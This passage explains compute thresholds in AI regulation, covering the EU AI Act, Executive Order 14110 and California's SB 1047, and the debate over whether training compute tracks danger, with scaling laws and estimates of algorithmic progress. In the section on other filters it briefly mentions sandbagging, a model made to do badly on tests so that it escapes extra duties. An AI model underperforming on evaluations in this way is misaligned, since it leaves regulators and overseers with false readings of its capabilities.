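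Some of these criteria measure reach more than capability. The number of users is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but it affects how many people would suffer if the model failed. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes designation as a way to capture models whose impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced ones. Heim and Koessler found it somewhat unclear what "equivalent" means, and expected the compute threshold to matter more in the near term because it was the most concrete test.

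Designation partly solves the problem of small but dangerous models, though someone has to notice the model and persuade the Commission to act. It also applies only to general-purpose models, so it does not help with a specialised model, however dangerous.

Article 52 gives providers a right to object and requires them to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, when a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or when they know that it will. The requirement is easy to apply above 10^25, since the provider can calculate the total. Below 10^25, a provider would have to compare its model with its competitors' best to know whether it had to notify the Commission.

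When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. People disagree about what the provider has to show. Heim and Koessler thought it could rely on evaluations and risk assessments showing that the model was not dangerous, and could then stop further testing and drop precautions that had proved unnecessary. Maldonado describes the provider's task as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A model that equals the best in the world but that careful testing shows to be harmless could therefore leave the category on Heim and Koessler's reading but not on Maldonado's. The Commission took up this question in later guidelines.

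Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial tests. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The US order never required providers to run tests. Article 55 does not specify how to evaluate a model, because lawmakers left the details to codes of practice. Heim and Koessler hoped that those codes would make the required safeguards depend on test results.

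### Where 10^25 came from

The figure appeared late in the negotiations. The *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a draft from early December, already contained the presumption at 10^25 in nearly its final form, although it gave the power of designation to the Commission's AI Office rather than the Commission itself. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites press reports from November and December suggesting that negotiators might have lowered the figure at least tenfold, from above 10^26, in under three weeks.

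The negotiators published no calculation to support either number. The European Commission later explained that the threshold was meant to single out the most advanced models, and that training a model of this size cost tens of millions of euros. This does not explain why danger should begin at that threshold.

The choice between the two figures determined whether the threshold would cover any known model, since none was above 10^26. By July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, the developer of one model available in the EU had officially reported training compute above 10^25. The model was Inflection-2, from the American start-up Inflection. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above 10^25. Estimates were needed because leading developers had largely stopped publishing their training compute. A legal duty to notify the Commission would give it this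 missing information.

### SB 1047: compute and cost

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, initially used the same compute threshold as the executive order. The bill would have required developers to test whether the models it covered could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

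The version that the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer if the developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers would have judged this using common benchmarks of general performance. The purpose of the second criterion was to keep the bill from becoming obsolete as better algorithms produced the same capability from less compute.

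Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the state Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance clause and added a cost test, so it covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Developers were to calculate the cost from average cloud-computing prices at the start of training.

The cost test was meant to stop the bill from reaching smaller companies as computing became cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024, they would cost about $50 million in 2026 and $25 million in 2028. A compute threshold alone would therefore cover more companies each year, but with the cost test, a developer in 2028 could use about 4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

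*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that the amendment reversed the bill's approach to future changes. The earlier performance clause was meant to keep the bill from missing efficient, capable models, whereas the cost test was meant to keep it from covering cheap ones. As prices fell, $100 million would have bought more compute, raising the effective compute threshold while better algorithms made the models below it more capable. A state agency could not have fully corrected this, because the final bill let it change the compute figures from 2027 but fixed the $100 million cost threshold in the statute.

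The same paper predicted that the cost test would make no immediate difference, because it estimated that 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million. They counted only the final training run and assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip rented for $1.80 an hour, a price they called rather optimistic. At that price, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would have exempted some models above the compute threshold from the start.

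The final bill also set a lower threshold for companies that modified an existing covered model. The modified version counted as a covered model in its own right if fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Few companies would have reached this threshold at the time. The most compute-heavy fine-tuning of a large model that Heim and Koessler knew of used about 14% as much compute as pre-training. For a base model trained with 10^26 operations, that is 1.4 × 10^25, less than half of what the bill required. The $10 million condition would rarely have mattered, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost at least twice that in 2024 on either estimate. The threshold was high enough to exempt a start-up that adapted a large model for its customers, while covering a company that retrained one on a huge scale.

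### The veto and the defence of the bill

The 10^26 threshold drew criticism from opposite directions. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz thought it would cover too much, and asked on a podcast what would happen if 10^26 was "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer". He also rejected the assumption that only a few big companies would ever build the most capable models. The bill would have allowed a model that could cure cancer but required its developer to test it, and Horowitz's firm argued that such burdens could crush start-ups.

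Wiener replied in a letter to the firm that the threshold was a clear way to exclude many models that, on current evidence, "lack the ability to cause critical harm". He wrote that developers had already tested existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that the bill would not cover those models. This argument supports setting the threshold above every existing model. It gives less reason to exempt future models that use the same amount of compute as existing ones, but more efficiently.

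Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, mainly because he thought it would cover too little. In his veto message, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could falsely reassure the public, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

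The objection about smaller models applied more strongly to the bill after it was amended. The Assembly had removed the performance clause, which would have covered some models trained with less than 10^26 operations, in response to complaints that the bill was too broad. But even the May version would have missed the specialised models that concerned Newsom, because its test for smaller models used benchmarks of general performance, on which a model that excels only at designing toxins would do badly.

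Supporters of the bill had already conceded that the threshold was imperfect. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, told ABC News that the number of operations was by general consensus the best measure available. He accepted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing. Both Wiener and the Biden administration treated 10^26 as provisional. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, thought that people had proposed the measure in good faith but that it was already becoming obsolete, as developers did more with smaller models.

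Aguirre's point also applies to Newsom's veto. If small specialised models can be as dangerous as large general ones, a legislature has a reason to add a rule for them, as the executive order had done for biology, but not a reason to leave large models untested. Newsom's objection is more convincing as a warning that a size threshold is not enough by itself. A year later, he signed a different California law that kept the 10^26 threshold.

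### Above, at or below the frontier

None of the three figures came from a measurement of where danger begins, so the best way to compare them is by their position relative to the models that existed at the time. Heim and Koessler divided the possibilities into three ranges as of mid-2024:

| Position of the line | Training compute in mid-2024 | Rule or proposal | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
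| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | Executive Order 14110, SB 1047 | Only future models |
| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | EU AI Act | The leading existing models and their successors |
| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | A moratorium from 10^24, proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023 | Many older and smaller models as well |

Setting the threshold above the training compute of any existing model makes sense if existing models cannot cause extreme harm and new dangers are most likely to come with greater scale. It gives the government early notice of the least understood models without regulating other developers. But existing models can improve after training. The executive order's threshold was only about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and post-training improvements can be equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Even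 the low end of that range could have made GPT-4 about as capable as a model trained at the threshold.

Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could allow for this by setting the threshold lower, perhaps by a factor of ten. They also doubted that post-training would let a model overtake others trained with vastly more compute, since the larger models would benefit from the same methods. But a smaller model could still become dangerous, because danger depends on what a model can do and not on whether a better one exists.

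Regulators who set the threshold at the level of the most advanced models assume that some existing models may already be close to dangerous. By 2024 several developers had reported that their models had no dangerous capabilities, but others might not have tested for them, and governments might want to check the claims for themselves. Britain took a similar approach at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It defined frontier AI as models that matched or exceeded the most advanced of the day, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, but it set no numerical threshold. The drawback of this approach is that some developers will run expensive tests on models that prove harmless.

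A threshold below the frontier would be reasonable if even older models might have undiscovered abilities, or if society was adapting too slowly to known abilities. It gives the widest margin of safety but creates the most work for regulators. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that only two models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by mid-2024. It considered a threshold below the frontier unwarranted at the time because smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks.

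Where a threshold should be set also depends on what happens to developers above it. Heim and Koessler argued that stricter requirements should, other things being equal, come with a higher threshold, because a mistake does more harm. The first two instruments did the opposite. The United States asked only for reports above 10^26, while the EU required testing, risk reduction and security above 10^25. The EU's combination is easier to defend because a provider can rebut the presumption if it is wrong. Miotti and Wasil's proposal contrasts most clearly with Heim and Koessler's advice, since it combined the lowest threshold with a halt to development.

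A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes lower relative to the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used in those runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it increases tenfold in about 20 months, which is the same factor that separates the EU's threshold from the higher American one.

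## 2024: the dispute over whether training compute tracks danger

Without a measurement of where danger begins, the case for the thresholds depended on the general reasoning that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Two papers examined this reasoning in 2024. Heim and Koessler thought compute was good enough for choosing which models to test. But Sara Hooker, head of Cohere For AI, a research lab within the AI company Cohere, thought compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk.

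### From compute to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Researchers measure its error as loss, which for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. Researchers average the loss over text that the model did not see in training.

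Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this average changes with scale. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When they chose the best model size for each amount of compute, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The exponent is small, so each improvement takes a lot of compute. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, which lowers it by about 3.4%. Multiplying the compute by ten, the gap between the EU and US thresholds, lowers the loss by about 11%. The pattern held over a roughly hundred-millionfold increase in compute.

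Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to spend a larger budget. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice gave models too little data. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results to a formula:

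L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens, increase. As compute grows, loss is lowest when parameters and data increase at about the same rate, so ten times the compute requires roughly 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the results of short training runs partly from losses measured midway through longer ones, which skewed their estimate towards large models.

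Hoffmann and colleagues tested their correction on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ noticeably in ability, depending on how their developers spend it. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but many developers now exceed it on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training a small model for longer than the rule suggests produces one that is cheap to run. A larger model could have reached the same loss with less compute, so the small model's training compute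 somewhat overstates its ability.

This is still the best-supported step in the argument, although it is a pattern in past data and could change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as local empirical models because their slope can differ between ranges of experiments.

### From prediction error to capability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not show whether a model can do a particular task. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some such jumps may come from all-or-nothing scoring, as Schaeffer argued in 2023. Heim and Koessler noted that larger models did worse on a few tasks, although performance on some of those tasks recovered with further scaling.

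*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the weak point of compute thresholds is the difficulty of predicting dangerous skills from compute. Scaling laws reliably predict a model's loss, but regulators need to know when a dangerous skill will appear. Coding skill has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have improved erratically. Researchers often fit scaling curves to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires training a model, and policymakers then want to extend those curves far beyond the data.

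The largest recent study of this link partly supports both camps. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to separate the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer, and attributed the remaining differences in scores to the individual models.

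With date and developer held constant, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%. But compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Among models from the same developer and period, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much from 10^25 operations as one at the 10th percentile would get from about 4 × 10^26, a 41-fold gap. On a test of difficult mathematics the gap was 186-fold, which suggests that compute is a poorer guide to a specific skill than to general ability.

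Compute mattered much more for the best models. In the same analysis, it accounted for 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the top model in the last. A compute threshold therefore works fairly well for finding the models most likely to lead the field, but poorly for ranking the others.

MMLU-Pro does not measure dangerous abilities, and the data end in early 2025. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) also leaves out many of the top-performing models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1, because no estimate of their training compute existed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on several measures sped up at about the time such reasoning models appeared in 2024, and part of these models' ability comes from inference compute.

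### From capability to risk

A model's ability to help someone make a weapon is harmless if nobody who wants to make one can use the model. Heim and Koessler named three other influences on risk: how many people want to do harm and have the means, how well society can prevent or recover from an attack, and whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hooker pointed out that two models can use the same training compute even if only one of them has had safety training, so a compute threshold would treat them alike.

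Evidence on this link is scarce because catastrophes are rare, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* offers a little. Polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills. This is a reason not to assume that new capability quickly causes harm. But three months is a short time, and a poll about everyday incidents is weak evidence about the chance of an attack on a power grid.

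Uncertainty accumulates at each step from training compute to risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correlation is 0.9 between compute and loss, 0.8 between loss and capability, and 0.5 between capability and risk. If each step affects only the next, and does so linearly, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Compute would then explain only about 13% of the variation in risk, even though each individual correlation is at least 0.5. Heim and Koessler accepted this general point and called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

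### Why Heim and Koessler still preferred compute

Heim and Koessler's defence depended on what a regulator needs at the start of the process, when it has to pick out a few models from many. They listed six useful features of training compute:

1. It tracks risk to some extent.
2. It is a single number that a developer can calculate cheaply.
3. It is hard to reduce without making the model weaker.
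4. Developers can estimate it before training starts.
5. Outsiders can check it.
6. It rises with the cost of development, so the burden falls on companies with money.

Checking how much computing a developer used is easier than it sounds because most developers train on large clusters of chips, often rented from cloud companies. The cloud company can see how much computing a customer used without learning how the model works or what data it was trained on. A developer that knows in advance that a training run will exceed the threshold can also set up protections against theft before the model exists.

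The claim that compute is hard to reduce holds only for a given training method. With the same method, using less compute produces a weaker model, so a developer gains little by staying under the threshold. Better methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute. Heim and Koessler regarded these improvements as ordinary progress, not evasion, but in either case a regulator relying on the threshold would miss a dangerous model that fell below it.

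From these features they concluded that a crude measure should trigger duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as notifying the government and testing the model. They argued that expensive or permanent restrictions should be based on a more precise measure.

Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and studies the site more thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose, although having many users does not prove that a platform is harmful.

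Heim and Koessler thought most AI rules should ignore training compute, because bias in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model and copyright problems can arise with a model of any size. Later work adopted their idea of using compute as a first filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes thresholds as a way to select potentially dangerous models for closer attention. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) agrees but warns that a fixed threshold will cover more models each year.

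### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Hooker's main evidence was that small models often beat much larger ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. More and more large models scored below the best small one. For example, Falcon 180B did worse than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM did worse than the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23.

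Hooker attributed much of the improvement to better data and to techniques that add little or no training compute. Developers can train a small model on text written by a stronger one, teach it to use tools, or let it look up information. A model that can read up-to-date biology papers may be more dangerous than expected from its training compute. Real products also combine several models, each of which may fall below a threshold on its own.

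She also objected that governments had not justified their numbers, and that the US threshold directed attention to hypothetical future systems while existing ones were already causing harm. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers based on her essay, warned that this focus could divert safety staff from present risks. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in such rules.

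Hooker recommended replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically. Each year regulators would rank models by an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that concern them, and examine the top 5% to 10%. She compared this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises as incomes do. Regulators could rank general-purpose and specialised models separately.

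### How strong the objection is

The leaderboard comparisons are only limited evidence against compute thresholds, because they rank models by parameters and training compute also depends on the amount of data. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as much compute as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as many tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters but no less training compute. Hooker's examples are therefore strong evidence against a threshold based on parameters, but they do not show how much less compute the winning models used. Mertens and colleagues later measured compute directly, and their results give her broader point firmer support.

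A small model that beats an older large one may still fall short of the best current model. In October 2024, after Newsom's veto, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied to critics that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so testing them would still give early warning of new dangers. The article explicitly set aside whether thresholds should later be lowered to cover smaller models that acquire the same abilities.

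Heim and Koessler wrote that Hooker had identified relevant challenges but had misjudged what thresholds were for and misdescribed the existing rules. Both the US order and the AI Act instructed officials to update their thresholds. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate models below the threshold, and neither used the threshold alone to decide whether a company could release a model. Heim and Koessler are right on these points, although a power to update thresholds is useful only if officials use it. They do not answer Hooker's complaint that governments had never justified the numbers.

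Hooker's alternative of always examining the top 5% of models has its own problems. It would examine the same share whether every model that year was harmless or half were dangerous. The number examined would also depend on which models count. If hobbyists released 10,000 small models instead of 1,000, the top 5% would grow from 50 models to 500. And someone would have to run the tests behind the index on every model before ranking them. Transformer made a similar objection to abandoning thresholds altogether, arguing that regulators would have to order thousands of evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no extreme risk, at a cost many start-ups could not afford.

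Both sides think compute is a crude measure that needs updating and should not be used alone, but they disagree about whether it misses too many dangerous models to be useful as a first step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's warning and adds that inference compute and distillation have made the problem worse.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Heim and Koessler's answer to Hooker assumes that better measures will take over after the first step. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explained what those measures should be and why they cannot replace one another. (Koessler worked on both papers, and Anderljung led the 2023 proposal on frontier regulation.)

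A risk threshold sets how much expected harm is acceptable. For example, it might prohibit a model from raising the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Other industries use such limits. Under US aviation rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to more than a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year.

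Society ultimately cares about risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. There is little history to learn from, a general-purpose model can cause harm in countless ways, and a company that must keep risk below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Capability is easier to test, although its danger may depend on who can use it and how well society is prepared. Training compute is the easiest of the three to measure, but it is the least directly connected to harm.

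Koessler and colleagues therefore kept compute as the filter and capability tests as the main trigger for safeguards, and used risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds. A regulator would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then map the ways a model could lead to harm, and finally work out how capable a model would have to be to raise the risk above that level.

Without that last step, a company could set a strict capability threshold for cyberattacks and a lax one for biological weapons without noticing. Koessler and colleagues also found that companies tended to ask whether a capability could cause a disaster, but not how likely it was to do so. They wanted companies to use estimates only to inform decisions until the estimates improve. They rejected using compute to decide whether a company may release a model because it would skip most of this reasoning.

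### Other ways to choose models for testing

Heim and Koessler compared training compute with other measures that could serve as the filter. Their ratings, some of which appear below, are judgements rather than experimental results.

| Measure | How well it tracks risk | When it is known | How hard it is to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | Before training | Medium |
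| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Before training | Medium to high |
| Training compute | Medium | Before training | High |
| Capability tests, including benchmarks | Medium to high | After at least some training | Low to medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | After at least some training | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | Usually after release | High |

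Compute scores well because it is available early and hard to manipulate, and a filter needs both qualities. At least one other measure on this list tracks risk better.

Parameters are as easy to count as compute, but Gopher and Chinchilla show how misleading parameter counts can be. Developers can also remove parameters after training without weakening a model much. The quantity of data is easy to count too, but its quality matters just as much and has no standard measure.

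Benchmark scores are closer than training compute to what regulators want to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined many benchmarks into a single scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The scale assumes nothing about training compute, so it could identify an efficient small model that a compute threshold would miss. But a developer can choose tests that its model does well on, or make the model do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. High scores are usually good for business, but some developers will prefer low scores once high ones bring extra duties.

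The AI Act's criteria for designation also include the number of users, which reflects a model's reach more than its capability. Users can be counted only after release, which is too late for dangers that arise earlier, such as theft of the model.

Effective compute is meant to correct for better methods by measuring how much compute older methods would have needed to match a model's performance. Mertens and colleagues estimated that shared improvements made compute 7.5 times more effective between their first and last periods. By that estimate, a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations in the last period would count as 1.5 × 10^26 in first-period terms, enough to cross the US threshold. On the mathematics test the factor was 11, so the same run would count as 2.2 × 10^26. Because the result depends on the test, a regulator would have to choose one and defend the choice. Heim and Koessler thought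 effective compute was promising but, for the moment, suitable only for use inside companies.

They suggested combining measures as compute becomes a worse guide to danger, for example by adding capability tests to identify the most capable models and user numbers to identify the most widely used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047, likewise called thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advised lawmakers to allow both the measure and the cutoff to be changed.

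### A worked example with invented numbers

A compute threshold is an imperfect filter. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. If the threshold flags 40 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones, it raises 31 false alarms and misses one dangerous model.

The filter is informative even though most of the models it flags are not dangerous. Of the flagged models, 9 in 40 (22.5%) are dangerous, compared with 1 in 160 (about 0.6%) of the rest. Whether the filter is good enough depends on the burden of testing a model and the harm from missing a dangerous one.

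Suppose a full evaluation costs $2 million, always detects a dangerous model and lets the developer prevent the harm. The 31 false alarms would cost $62 million. Suppose also that each untested dangerous model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. The table compares the total cost of three policies at that risk and at ten times that risk.

| Policy | Cost of testing | Total cost if the chance is 1 in 1,000 | Total cost if the chance is 1 in 100 |
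|---|---|---|---|
| Test no models | $0 | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Test the 40 flagged models | $80 million | $180 million | $1.08 billion |
| Test all 200 models | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |

The filter is the best policy at the lower risk, but at the higher risk, the expected loss from the one model it misses exceeds the cost of testing every model. The two policies break even when that loss reaches $320 million, the cost of testing the other 160 models. This comparison assumes that money is the only limit. If every evaluation needed dozens of scarce specialists, as Anthropic's did for Mythos 5, testing all 200 models might be impossible at any price.

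The false alarms would cost much more if crossing the compute threshold automatically required heavy safeguards. At $20 million per model, safeguards for the 31 harmless models would add $620 million, nearly eight times the cost of testing all 40. This is the practical reason for Heim and Koessler's rule that crossing the threshold should trigger tests, and that most safeguards should depend on the results.

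Hooker's argument implies that the filter would catch fewer than nine of the ten dangerous models. If half of the ten were efficient small models, it might catch only five. The filter would then cost $580 million in total, even at a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster per model, and testing all 200 models would be cheaper.

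## Late 2024 to 2026: capable models that need less training compute

In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less training compute.

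Both releases gave critics of compute thresholds new material. OpenAI had improved o1 through extra training after the main run and through more computation per answer, which the thresholds do not count. DeepSeek-R1 was a strong model well below the legal lines. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters on each token, and reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

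6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. The figure excludes the further training that turned V3 into R1, but that training would have needed twice as much compute as V3 for R1 to reach the EU threshold. Maldonado later cited reasoning models and distillation as reasons two equally capable models could fall under different rules.

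A model below a threshold can match one above it in four main ways. Its developer can use better algorithms, train it to reason and let it reason for longer, teach it with the outputs of a stronger model, or choose training data for one field.

### Better algorithms

The largest known saving in compute from a better algorithm came from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. Chinchilla's new balance of parameters and data also saved compute. Companies continue to report further savings. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, says the design of its Kimi K3 model yields 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

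Researchers usually express overall progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. The most cited figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most people round to three.

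Several later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the result ranged from one to 50 times across three families of models. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, examined models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It got 16 or 60 times a year, depending on how it combined the trends at different capability levels. The paper measured how little compute later developers needed to reach a level that someone had already reached, which is the relevant measure for a threshold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated only about three times a year, but it used the falling price of using open models, so it measures the cost of running a model more than the cost of training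 one.

The estimates differ so much because few developers publish their training compute and benchmarks soon become too easy. Comparing a single pair of models can give absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Statistical models avoid such outliers but rely on assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

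OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI's essay derives a lower rate, two to five times a year, from direct comparisons of this and similar models. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, was ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought it unlikely to be a coincidence that several different methods all pointed to rapid progress.

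### What took 10^26 operations two years ago

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^26 / r^t after t years. At the traditional rate of three, the requirement after two years is:

10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

A model that the American threshold would have caught could then be rebuilt with little more compute than the EU threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly calculates that a training run that took 10,000 Nvidia H100s in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. With Ho's best guess of ten, the compute needed to rebuild the model drops to 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold.

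| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Compute needed after two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Epoch AI, low end | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 years 1 month |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1 year 3 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
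| 50 times | Epoch AI, high end | 4.0 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 625 after two years, so nobody can say with confidence how long a fixed threshold will keep covering models with a given ability. Official and academic summaries also give different ranges for the yearly fall in required compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two to six times, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites three to 60. According to that paper, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

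### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and coding exercises, and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. The model learns to break a problem into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach.

These models also perform better when they have more time to reason before answering. A model that uses 37 billion parameters on each token performs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations for every token it writes. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 100-token reply, it performs a hundred times as many operations on the question, but its training compute stays the same. Reinforcement learning does add to training compute, because it is part of training.

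In the best measurement of the gain, from August 2025, Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as older kinds of model would have done with roughly ten times the training compute. A gain of that size made reasoning as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since o1, compared with six points a year for models that do not reason. Developers also improved their data and enlarged their training runs over the same period, which may explain some of the difference.

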